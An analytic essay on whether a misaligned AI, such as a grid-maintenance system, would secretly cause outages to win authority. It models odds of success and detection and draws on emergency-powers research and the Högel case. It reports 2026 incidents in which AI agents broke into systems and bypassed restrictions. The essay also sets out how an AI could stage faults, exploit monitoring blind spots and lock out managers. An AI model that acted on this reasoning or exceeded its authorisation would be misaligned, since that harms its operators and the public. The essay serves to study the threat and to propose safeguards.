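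The instrumental convergence thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the model, no position is better for any final goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless they could already expect to get most of what they wanted or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't come close to absolute power and seeking more power often carries great risks. In that world, the thesis may be of little use for predicting what AIs will do.

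### Three routes to the same control

The grid system could try to get direct control of the equipment by seizing access, causing a crisis or doing useful work:

```
The grid system chooses
|
+-- Seize access
|     +-- the break-in works ................ control
|     +-- the managers stop it .............. shutdown
|
+-- Cause a crisis
|     +-- the managers grant control ........ control
|     +-- they buy new equipment instead .... no change
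|     +-- investigators find the cause ...... shutdown
|
+-- Do useful work
      +-- the managers grant control ........ control
      +-- they keep the approval step ....... no change
```

All three branches can end with the system in control. For most goals, instrumental convergence gives the system a reason to prefer control to no change, and no change to shutdown. This ranking isn't enough to identify the best branch, because the odds of each outcome differ between branches.

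Suppose control is worth 1 to the system, shutdown is worth 0 and its present position is worth x. Let g be the amount by which a crisis raises the probability of control compared with useful work, and let s be the probability that the crisis leads to shutdown. If useful work never leads to shutdown, as in the tree, then causing a crisis is better than useful work only if

g(1 − x) > sx.

The left side is what the AI gains from a better chance of control, and the right side is what it loses by risking its present position. If g and s are both ten percentage points, the AI gains from the crisis only if x is below 0.5. Convergence implies that x is between 0 and 1 for most goals, but that isn't enough to settle whether a crisis would benefit the AI. x depends on what the AI wants, and g and s depend on how managers and investigators behave.

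Tarsney distinguishes between agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please. A system that can already do most of what it wants has a high x and a lot to lose, while a system that gets nothing it values without control has an x close to 0. The second system should choose whichever branch makes control most likely. That might be making a crisis, but if the software were easy enough to break into, it would be a break-in.

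The prospect of near-absolute power doesn't easily justify the strategy. The thesis predicts power-seeking most confidently when an AI has such power within reach, because the AI would accept large risks to get it. But an AI that strong could probably break into the grid software without the managers' permission. The strategy makes more sense for an AI that is close to near-absolute power but still lacks something that people can grant and it can't take, such as access to well-defended weapons.

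An AI might not have to choose between doing useful work and manufacturing crises. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI with a more effective way of pursuing its goal could still seek power. People, for example, look after their health even though drinking water does more to keep them alive. This argument works well when the activities don't interfere with each other, but secretly creating a fault to cause a crisis puts at risk the trust the AI has earned through useful work.

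The preference for open options that Turner and colleagues describe also gives an AI some reason to put off a crisis, unless it expects to lose its chance soon. A system that does useful work this year can still cause an outage next year, but if its managers shut it down for causing an outage, it can't go back to useful work.

### Damage and revocation

A crisis can destroy things the AI would later want. Suppose that useful work and a crisis would both lead to control of a power grid, but the crisis would burn out a third of the transformers. With the intact grid, the AI could do everything it could do with the damaged one, if necessary by disconnecting the same transformers, and more. By Tarsney's definition, control of the intact grid therefore gives it more power. In this comparison, convergence favours useful work over the crisis. To make up for the damage, the crisis would have to make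 control more likely or quicker. The damage would be worse for the AI if it depended on the same grid for its own electricity.

Damage can also help the AI if it weakens people who might oppose it. Tarsney notes that power doesn't always come at someone else's expense. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. When people disagree and won't give way, however, one of them can be sure of getting what they want only if the others can't prevent it. A fault that disabled the engineers' manual controls might therefore increase the system's power even though it damaged the grid. But this would be ordinary sabotage, which doesn't depend on anyone asking the system for a remedy.

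People can also revoke the authority they delegate. The tree ends with the system in control, but the managers could reinstate the approval step a month later. Authority granted because of an emergency is especially easy to lose, because the reason for it disappears when the outages stop. The system could cause another outage to keep its authority, but it would risk discovery again. The managers could also revoke authority that the system had earned through useful work, but they would have less reason to do so while the work stayed good.

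Most goals give an AI a reason to prefer control that nobody can take back. An ambitious AI would therefore value delegated authority mainly as a step towards such control. A month of emergency power could be enough if the AI used it to lock its managers out, but temporary power would be worth much less to an AI that needed years. We can't infer from instrumental convergence how long a given AI would need.

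### Objections from Gallow and Thorstad

Gallow doubts that most agents would converge on seeking power. Like Tarsney, he imagines an agent with random desires, but he lets it care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. In Tarsney's model, control is the same outcome whether it follows a crisis or years of good work, whereas Gallow's agent might like or dislike blackouts for their own sake.

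Gallow proves that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. So if we knew only that an AI's desires were random, we should think it as likely to prefer useful work to a crisis as the reverse. He also shows that when there are three possible actions, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being the best. For the three branches in the tree, this puts the probability of choosing a crisis between 25 and 50 per cent. The same range would apply to any three actions, because it reflects only our ignorance of the AI's desires.

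Gallow does find that random desires produce some biases, including one towards actions that leave less to chance. This is measured by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of an action's results, so an action with a certain result scores 1 and one with four equally likely results scores 0.5. A manufactured crisis would probably have a low score because its results depend on the equipment, the managers and the investigators. Gallow similarly says that a plan to wipe out humanity might leave more to chance than the alternatives, because its results could depend on how people responded. The bias need not be strong. In one of his examples, the probabilities for three actions are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

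He also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later, but he warns against treating it as a bias towards safety. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. An agent with random desires that makes a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of the available plans begin with playing. A series of secret faults has a similar structure, since each fault that escapes notice leaves the system free to cause another. But useful work also leaves the system with choices later, so the bias gives no clear reason to prefer the faults.

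Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow mostly analyses one-off decisions, whereas dangerous power-seeking would probably involve a sequence of them. They add that nothing in his shorter discussion of sequences contradicts the thesis. This is a fair defence of the general claim that AIs would seek power, but it gives less support to the claim that they would manufacture crises. Whether a crisis would benefit an AI more than useful work still depends on the details of the sequence.

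Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. If power just means the ability to achieve your goals without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney answers that his results aren't trivial, because they show that agents will sometimes give something up or run a risk to gain power. This seems right, although his results don't show how much an agent would give up.

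Thorstad's objections are to the theorem. One is that Turner and colleagues show at most that agents would tend to avoid shutdown and keep their options open. They only conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense. An AI could also want more options for a harmless purpose, such as saving whales.

Another objection is a thought experiment in which developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the agent's world, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If real agents would go in, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If they would stay out because they could see that all the sheep-counting was much the same, the number of options is a poor guide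 to behaviour.

The most important objection for manufactured crises is that shuffled goals are weak evidence of the goals an agent actually has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to those outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would make the crimes outnumber the kind acts, but wouldn't make him much more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, there are probably many more ways to break a power grid than to maintain it, but this is no evidence that a maintenance system will want to break it.

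Thorstad thinks training makes extreme misalignment less likely than the shuffling suggests. He chose GPT-4o, a language model far from the best available, and asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This shows the model can recognise a bad plan, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do during months of unsupervised work. The objection is also mainly about how common misaligned AIs will be. A misaligned AI, by definition, has goals its developers didn't intend, although those goals may still be mild or include some concern for people.

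Tarsney accepts part of this criticism. Responding to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he agrees that the existing theorems depend on restrictive assumptions, and he doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals. He defends only the more modest view that power is useful for most goals, and he thinks it is still unclear how hard it will be to reliably remove the resulting tendency to seek power. He says that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution about power-seeking of every kind, but it doesn't make a manufactured crisis more likely than a break-in.

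Carlsmith's reply relies less on random goals. In his 2021 report he wrote that power is useful "almost by definition", but he claimed only that AIs pursuing problematic objectives would generally have an incentive to gain it, other things equal. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith 2025) sets out further conditions. The AI must be able to plan, its motivations must extend over a long period, and seeking power must be its best option given its circumstances. The last condition depends partly on how easy it would be to take over and how well people control the AI. This answers the complaint that convergence alone can't predict behaviour, but only by adding assumptions about the AI's situation.

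### What else the strategy needs

Instrumental convergence gives a misaligned AI a reason to want what a successful crisis would bring, but no general reason to prefer a crisis to other ways of getting it. It also gives the AI a reason to avoid a crisis that would damage useful resources or put its future options at risk.

Manufacturing a crisis is a reasonable choice for an AI only if several further conditions hold. Its goals must extend far enough ahead for later authority to matter, and it must be getting so little of what it wants now that it is willing to take the risk. It must have no other goals that give it enough reason to avoid the harm a crisis would cause. It must also be unable to get the same authority more easily by breaking into systems, doing good work or waiting for a natural crisis. It must have good reason to expect that people will respond by giving it authority, and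 that it can use that authority before they discover the cause or take the authority back.

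## How reliably a crisis leads people to hand over authority

A manufactured crisis pays off only if people respond to it in a particular way, and the AI has limited control over how they respond. For the grid system to get what it wants, five things have to happen:

1. **Scale:** the outages are bad enough to alarm the managers but don't run out of control.
2. **Blame:** the managers don't blame AI for them.
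3. **Remedy:** the managers want a remedy that uses AI, rather than new transformers or more crews.
4. **Choice:** they choose this system rather than a competitor's.
5. **Duration:** they leave it in control for long enough to be useful to it.

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of five conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

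If each of the five steps has a 0.7 chance of success, the whole plan's chance of success, P, is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The plan will probably fail even though each step will probably work. For P to reach 0.5, each step would need a probability of about 0.87. A single weak step can also make failure likely. If four steps have a probability of 0.9 and the fifth has 0.2, P is only about 0.13.

These numbers are invented, but they help to show that some failures would cost the system more than others:

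| Step that fails | Chance that the plan ends there | Likely result for the grid system |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 30% | Nobody pays much attention, or the grid collapses and takes the system's own computers with it |
| Blame | 21% | The managers restrict the system or shut it down |
| Remedy | 15% | The managers buy equipment, and the system's permissions stay the same |
| Choice | 10% | A competing system gets control |
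| Duration | 7% | The system has control for a while and then loses it |

The steps don't always come in this order. If the managers give the system control in January but start to suspect it in March, the plan fails because the authority doesn't last.

### When the product misleads

The formula is exact if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, which is easy to forget when estimating the steps one at a time.

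Multiplying the average chances of each step gives too low a result if the same circumstances help with several steps. Suppose half of all electricity companies trust AI and half are wary of it. The first step has a 0.7 chance of success in either kind of company, and each of the last four has a 0.9 chance in a trusting company and a 0.5 chance in a wary one. Each step then has an average chance of 0.7, and multiplying the five averages gives 17 per cent again. But the plan would succeed in 46 per cent of trusting companies and 4 per cent of wary ones, which averages out at 25 per cent. Managers who don't blame AI for an outage are more likely to work at a trusting company, so they are more likely to want an AI remedy. An AI that could tell the two kinds of company apart would succeed more often by targeting the trusting ones.

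Multiplying the chances of each step gives too high a result if something that helps with one step gets in the way of another. A fault that blacks out a single street is easy to contain but gives the managers little reason to change anything, while one that blacks out a whole region gets their attention but is harder to contain and brings in outside investigators. Multiplying the small fault's chance of staying under control by the large fault's chance of alarming the managers would combine figures from two different crises, and no single crisis would have both.

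The method is also slightly biased against the strategy, because almost any plan looks unlikely if you divide it into enough steps. A system that tries to earn trust through useful work also needs its managers to notice the good work, decide that it justifies more authority, and not replace the system with a competitor.

The formula also leaves out repeated attempts. If the system could make five independent attempts, each with a 0.17 chance of success, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts wouldn't be independent. Managers who bought new transformers after the first outage would need the system less after the second, and each new fault would give investigators more evidence.

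### States of emergency

No AI is known to have manufactured a crisis to gain authority, so the closest evidence comes from human politics. Governments often gain power in emergencies. Covid-19 led 99 governments to declare a state of emergency in the spring of 2020. Such declarations usually shift power from parliament and the courts to the executive and restrict citizens' rights.

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a country's democratic qualities were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. An earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 per cent.

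Both figures are relative. For example, if a democracy had a hypothetical 4 per cent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 7 per cent. The figures also don't prove that emergencies cause the decline. In the earlier edition, Lührmann and Rooney compared a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and can also make it worse. A government that already wants to weaken the courts may be more likely to declare an emergency.

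The kind of crisis may matter too. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, found that in established democracies between 1973 and 2018, democracy tended to decline when governments declared emergencies over man-made events at home, but not when there was a natural disaster. Beacham and Hafner-Burton (2024), in *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, report that natural disasters made democratic decline 1.5 times more likely across nearly 100 democracies. The two studies differ on natural disasters, perhaps partly because they covered different countries. Beacham and Hafner-Burton found the effect mainly in states with little capacity to respond to public grievances, and such states may be rarer among established democracies.

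If Peltz is right, an AI might gain more from a crisis that looks like the work of an enemy, such as a crime wave, than from a series of transformer faults that look like bad luck. But an apparent enemy gives people someone to search for. The evidence about terrorism, an obvious man-made threat, is also thin. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, argues that people often claim terrorism leads to democratic decline with little theory or evidence.

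All of this is hard to apply to AI, because a government in an emergency has already passed most of the five steps. It can usually start the process of declaring the emergency itself, and it doesn't have to compete with other governments for the job. The grid system has to wait for its managers to decide that they want an AI remedy and that this system should provide it. The research on states of emergency is therefore some evidence about what happens to authority after people grant it, but very little evidence about how likely they are to grant it to a particular AI. It also doesn't separate out the emergencies that governments manufactured. An AI could exploit a natural crisis in the same way without causing anything.

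Rules can limit what anyone gains from an emergency. Peltz found that abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and opposition parties that could investigate the government. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, studied natural disasters and found that basic human rights suffered more where a state of emergency was easier to declare. To their surprise, more people also died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

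An electricity company can have similar rules. If it decides in advance that an AI's emergency access expires after 48 hours and that two engineers must approve any extension, the AI gains much less from an outage, however worried the managers are.

### Whether the authority lasts

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments keep some of the powers they acquire in an emergency, which he called the ratchet effect. Coyne describes its five stages in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*. At first, government grows at its normal rate. When a crisis comes, citizens demand that the government act, and it expands quickly. The expansion reaches a peak, and then the government shrinks as the crisis passes. But it doesn't shrink all the way, so its later growth starts from a higher level than it would have reached without the crisis.

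Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, lists some of what remains after a crisis: agencies that keep operating, laws that stay in force and court decisions that become precedents. He thought the most important change was in what the public believed a government should do.

Higgs drew mainly on American history, especially the two world wars and the Great Depression. These were enormous crises in one country, so they can't show how often a smaller crisis has lasting effects. Nobody can observe how large the government would have become without them.

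The ratchet effect is only a partial reason for an AI to manufacture a crisis, because governments give up some of their emergency powers afterward. An AI that needs all the authority it was granted at the height of a crisis may not keep it all. Higgs also thought that governments expand in a crisis only if people already believe that government should deal with such problems. By the same reasoning, managers who already see AI as the obvious way to run a grid might turn to it after an outage, while others might hire more engineers.

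Still, authority can outlast an emergency for ordinary reasons. Suppose the company drops the approval step during a bad winter and reassigns the engineer who approved changes. By summer, restoring the step would mean hiring and training someone, and the managers might not bother if the grid is running well.

Turkey shows how temporary powers can lead to permanent ones. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how the government declared a state of emergency after a failed coup in 2016. The emergency lasted until 2018, and during it the government adopted a new constitution that has since allowed President Erdoğan to govern by decree. An AI that used a month of emergency control to lock out its managers would be doing much the same.

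Hungary has relied more on renewing its emergencies. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* recounts that in March 2020 parliament gave Prime Minister Viktor Orbán the power to rule by decree indefinitely because of Covid-19. A state of emergency over migration had been in place since 2015, and the country later declared another over the war in Ukraine. An AI that relied on renewals would likewise keep needing new crises.

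The Israel Democracy Institute's researchers chose five countries that had all become less democratic, so their study can't measure how often emergency powers lead to permanent ones. They point out that many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down.

### Who gets the credit

The strategy also depends on people rewarding whoever supplies the remedy. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested a similar idea in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They compared American presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. Their analysis accounted for lasting differences between counties and for national changes from one election to the next.

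When a county received more disaster relief, the president's party won more votes there. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and the party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 of relief. Voters rewarded only direct payments to individuals, not collective help such as clearing debris. They didn't reward spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage.

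Managers can see a system restore power within an hour, but they can't see the outages it prevented. A system that prevents faults for years might therefore get less authority than one that is good at repairing them, which would make useful work a less reliable route to control than it first appears. This is some of the best evidence that a crisis could help an AI more than quiet competence would.

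But the result doesn't show that causing a disaster would help. Healy and Malhotra compared counties that received different amounts of relief, adjusting for the damage they had suffered. A president would gain by causing a disaster only if voters rewarded the relief more than they punished the damage. Healy and Malhotra estimated that damage slightly hurt the president's party, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Beacham and Hafner-Burton also describe voters who become disillusioned with the government's performance after disasters and turn against the party in power. A maintenance system with repeated outages on its record likewise risks being blamed for them.

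The reward in the study was also small, just votes for a party already in office. Giving an AI control of a power grid is a bigger decision than voting for the same party again, and managers may investigate more carefully first.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters undervalue prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, of whom 69 per cent said they would put prevention before relief and 20 per cent said the opposite. Respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who spent more on prevention. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may fail to reward prevention in real elections because they rarely hear about it.

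People might give more far-sighted answers in a survey than at the ballot box. Gilens and colleagues tried to check this by looking at ballot measures on disaster prevention, and found that voters passed them as often as other measures. If they are right, the grid system can get credit more safely by showing its managers the worn parts it found and the failures it prevented. Managers who regularly review near misses are much better placed to reward this work than voters who hear about disasters on the news.

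### How people responded to AI incidents in 2026

In 2026, people had to respond to several serious incidents that they knew AI agents had caused. An agent is an AI system that can use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website, according to Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*. OpenAI has since said its agents affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems. The most serious incident it had identified was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

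The main response was to restrict AI or examine it more closely. The Australian incident contributed to a parliamentary inquiry, and the government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell it what had happened. OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own tests had found that the model didn't reliably stay within the scope of its task or ask for authorisation before taking certain actions. The cancellation wasn't a response to one particular incident, but it concerned the same sort of behaviour.

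Companies also interrupted work already under way. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations of its models. Later in September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

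None of these responses gave more authority to the agents that had caused the trouble. Some of the restrictions also affected other models from the same company. An AI that expected later models to share its goals would count this as a further loss. But the first pause in training lasted only two weeks, and the White House accord is voluntary.

The companies may have gained some influence. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that if only the companies building a technology can understand it, only they can credibly define its risks. Fear of rogue agents may also help companies sell AI defences. But neither would necessarily help a misaligned AI. Its developers are best placed to retrain it, so giving them more authority could make its position worse.

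These incidents show only what happens when people know that an AI was responsible. They are not evidence of how people would respond to a crisis whose cause stayed hidden, or of how often a cause stays hidden.

The agents don't seem to have wanted authority, either. According to the Indian Express, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers who have been sceptical that AI will escape human control, point out that the agents were still trying to complete tasks people had given them, and that there is little evidence so far that they had lasting goals of their own. An AI that did want authority would presumably try to cause a problem that made it look useful, whereas these incidents made AI look dangerous. The incidents may also have made it harder for an AI to gain authority by manufacturing a crisis, since managers who have read about them are more likely to suspect an AI when something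 goes wrong.

### Seizing control instead

Direct power-seeking has fewer steps than manufacturing a crisis. The grid system would have to break into the control software and then stop people from taking control back. If each step had a 0.7 chance of success, the plan would succeed 49 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the manufactured crisis. But people would probably start to resist as soon as they noticed the break-in. If their resistance lowered each step's chance of success to 0.41, the two strategies would be equally reliable.

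Human rulers also have to consider this resistance. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney argue that even dictators now try to avoid sudden moves such as military coups, which could provoke mass uprisings or foreign intervention. A state of emergency lets a ruler gain power while appearing to respect the law.

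People can resist quickly, as they did in South Korea. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law and ordered the army to seize the National Assembly. Large crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted the takeover, and some members of the security forces hesitated. The attempt failed that night, and Yoon later lost the presidency. He had used an emergency power, but so openly and abruptly that people saw it as an attempt to seize control.

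The failed coup in Turkey allows a more direct comparison, because the plotters lost while Erdoğan used the resulting emergency to extend his power. But Erdoğan was already president, and in the Israel Democracy Institute's account he exploited the coup attempt rather than staging it. The example is therefore better evidence for the benefits of exploiting a crisis from a trusted position than for the benefits of manufacturing one.

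An AI may face less resistance than these cases suggest. Yoon needed soldiers to obey him, and some hesitated. An AI that takes over control software can operate the switches without anyone's obedience. But disconnecting an AI might take only a few engineers, far fewer people than it takes to remove a president. Which difference matters more depends on how quickly the company's engineers can shut the AI down and how well the company can run the grid without it.

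A failed attempt to seize control is also likely to reveal that the AI is misaligned, whereas a manufactured crisis can fail without revealing anything. In the example with five steps at 0.7, there is about a one-in-three chance that the managers buy equipment instead, choose a competitor or later take back the authority they granted. In most of those cases, the AI could continue its ordinary work and perhaps try again, as long as nobody had worked out what caused the outages.

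## How likely the AI is to be caught

Each outage the grid system causes gives people another opportunity to work out what happened. Suppose they have an independent chance p of detecting the AI's part in any one crisis, where detection means noticing that it took actions it wasn't authorised to take. The AI escapes detection in one crisis with probability 1 − p and in n crises with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that someone catches it within n crises is

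1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 0.1, this is 41 per cent after five crises and 65 per cent after ten.

A single crisis can therefore be a reasonable gamble for an AI even when a series of them would be a bad one. Suppose, as before, that secret sabotage improves the grid system's chances of winning direct control only if the total risk of discovery is below 25 per cent. Then p, the risk of discovery for each fault, must be below 25 per cent if one fault is enough, below 5.6 per cent if it takes five, and below 2.8 per cent if it takes ten.

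### Patterns and blind spots

The formula is only right if one crisis doesn't change the chance of detection in the next. In practice, investigators learn from earlier crises. An engineer who puts the first transformer failure down to bad luck may look harder at the third, when there are three sets of records to compare. If p starts at 10 per cent and rises by ten percentage points with each crisis, the chance of detection within five crises is 85 per cent instead of 41 per cent.

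The chances of catching each crisis may also be correlated in a way that helps the AI, because one flaw in the monitoring could hide every crisis. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the company's monitoring has such a flaw, and that otherwise it has a 20 per cent chance of catching each crisis. The chance of detection in the first crisis is still 10 per cent. After ten crises it is only 45 per cent, and it can't rise above 50 per cent unless someone finds the flaw.

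Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an oversight that had a similar effect. Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The test machines should have been sealed off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that provided the tests, knew about the mistake or checked the records closely enough to notice the break-ins. When Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 test runs, it found all three incidents within two days. Many cases that share a flaw can in this way go unnoticed for months and then be found together.

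The same flaw may affect several developers. Irregular was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

An AI that has got away with five crises might conclude that the monitoring has a blind spot. With the numbers above, it should raise the probability it gives to a blind spot from 50 to 75 per cent. But this assumes that the AI would know if someone had caught it, and investigators who suspect an AI have good reason to keep quiet while they gather evidence.

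### The nurse Niels Högel

The closest human case of repeated manufactured emergencies is that of Niels Högel, a German nurse who secretly gave patients drugs that caused cardiac emergencies so that he could impress his colleagues by resuscitating them. He did this between 2000 and 2005, at hospitals in Oldenburg and then Delmenhorst. Courts have convicted him of 85 murders, and some estimates put the number of victims as high as 300. He caused the problem, hid his part in it and supplied the remedy. His crimes don't quite meet the fourth condition for a manufactured crisis, because he wanted admiration more than authority.

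There were warning signs years before anyone stopped him. Staff at Oldenburg noticed that resuscitations and deaths had become more common and that many of them happened on his shifts. The hospital eventually got him to leave, but it gave him a good reference and didn't go to the police. Deaths then rose at Delmenhorst too. In June 2005 a fellow nurse caught him interfering with a patient's treatment, and a blood test found a drug that no doctor had prescribed. He still killed another patient before the hospital removed him. Investigators took many more years, and exhumed more than a hundred bodies, to establish the scale of his crimes. In 2022 a court acquitted seven former colleagues and superiors of aiding him by failing to act.

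If each of those 85 murders had carried an independent 10 per cent risk of detection, his chance of going undetected through all of them would have been about one in 8,000. For an even chance, the risk per murder would have had to be about 0.8 per cent. Cardiac arrests are common among seriously ill patients, so his colleagues could infer very little from a single one. The pattern was more revealing, but several people saw parts of it and did not act.

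But Högel is an extreme case. Killers who are caught early rarely become some of the most prolific in history, so his record is weak evidence of how long such schemes usually last. Benjamin Geen, a British nurse, was convicted of giving patients drugs that stopped their breathing so that he could revive them. He was arrested after about two months. Most of his patients had minor complaints, such as dislocated shoulders, and staff noticed that they kept having respiratory failures when he was treating them. Some statisticians dispute his conviction.

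The grid system would be harder to catch than either nurse in one respect. Colleagues could compare a nurse's shifts with everyone else's, but an AI that runs maintenance around the clock is always on duty, so the company would have to compare its outages with those on other grids or with those from before it installed the AI. However, the company can keep a detailed log of the AI's actions, while Högel's employers had no complete record of what he did on each shift.

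### Grimes's model of secrets

Högel was the only person who had to keep his secret. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) modelled how long a secret shared by many people is likely to last, to try to show that hoaxes as large as a faked moon landing would soon have come out.

In his model, N people know the secret, and each has a small chance q of giving it away in a year, either deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

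φ = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Grimes uses this as the yearly rate of leaks. If N stays constant, the probability that the secret comes out within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated q from three scandals: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, misleading forensic evidence from the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated. For example, at most 30,000 people knew about the surveillance, and it took about six years to come out. He assumed that by then it had at least an even chance of coming out, which makes q at least 4 in a million.

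With that figure, a secret shared by 1,000 people has about a 4 per cent chance of coming out within ten years. The FBI scandal, which Grimes thought involved about 500 people, gives a value of q that is 60 times higher, which raises the chance to 89 per cent. The model is therefore a rough guide at best, but with either value, secrets become harder to keep as more people learn them.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that the formula didn't work when the number of conspirators changed. It applied the rate of leaks at the end of the period to the whole period, so the calculated probability that the secret had already come out could fall as conspirators died, which makes no sense. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that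 adds up the risk over time. His results for a constant number of conspirators still stand.

Other problems come from the model's assumptions. The model includes only leaks by insiders, treats one leak as enough to end the conspiracy, and assumes that leaks are independent. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes the process as memoryless, which means that a secret kept for twenty years is as likely to come out in the next year as one that began yesterday, if the same number of people know each.

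*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) argues that we can't tell what proportion of conspiracies fail, because we can't count the undiscovered ones. Hagen adds that a leak often changes little, because people may not believe it or be able to check it, as with the supposed confessions to a part in President Kennedy's assassination. Grimes accepted that studying only exposed conspiracies might make his estimates of q too high, but he thought he had more than made up for this by using very generous figures for the number of people involved. His view seems plausible for large scandals, but nobody can test it against secrets that never came out.

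### Copies of one model

Copies of one AI aren't independent in the way Grimes's model requires, so counting each copy as a conspirator would misapply the model. People give away secrets because of guilt, quarrels or carelessness, which vary from person to person. Copies of an AI have the same training, so a question that leads one copy to confess may well lead the others to confess too.

The chance of a confession depends heavily on whether the participants act independently. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of confessing this year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. If 1,000 copies of an AI each have the same 0.1 per cent chance, but either all confess or all stay quiet, the chance of a confession is still 0.1 per cent. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they work on different tasks and receive different information.

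More copies also leave more evidence. Each has its own tasks and records, and investigators need to find only one that made a mistake. Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders, which is probably the main danger for an AI. Even his highest value of q would give a single AI keeping its own secret for ten years only about a 0.2 per cent chance of exposure, which is far too low an estimate of the chance that engineers would find out. Anthropic could search 141,006 test runs for signs of a break-in, which no investigator could do with the memories of 30,000 government employees.

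### How long discovery took in 2026

Several real cases from 2026 give some idea of how long an AI's unauthorised actions can go unnoticed. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model also got into three companies' systems during tests by Irregular. The table compares these cases with Anthropic's.

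| | OpenAI: Medicare portal | Anthropic: three organisations | Google: three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | April onwards | May |
| Developer knows | By 12 August | 23–24 July | End of July |
| Delay before the developer knows | About 8 weeks | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | 9–13 weeks |
| Public disclosure | By 24 September | 30 July | 18 September |
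| Further delay before the public knows | About 6 weeks | 6 days | About 7 weeks |

These delays might have been longer if OpenAI's agents hadn't broken into Hugging Face in July. That incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests and led Irregular to find the Gemini break-ins, which it then reported to Google. It also prompted OpenAI to review earlier activity, which is how the company found the Medicare case, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays OpenAI's account. An AI's risk of detection can therefore rise because of what another company's AI did.

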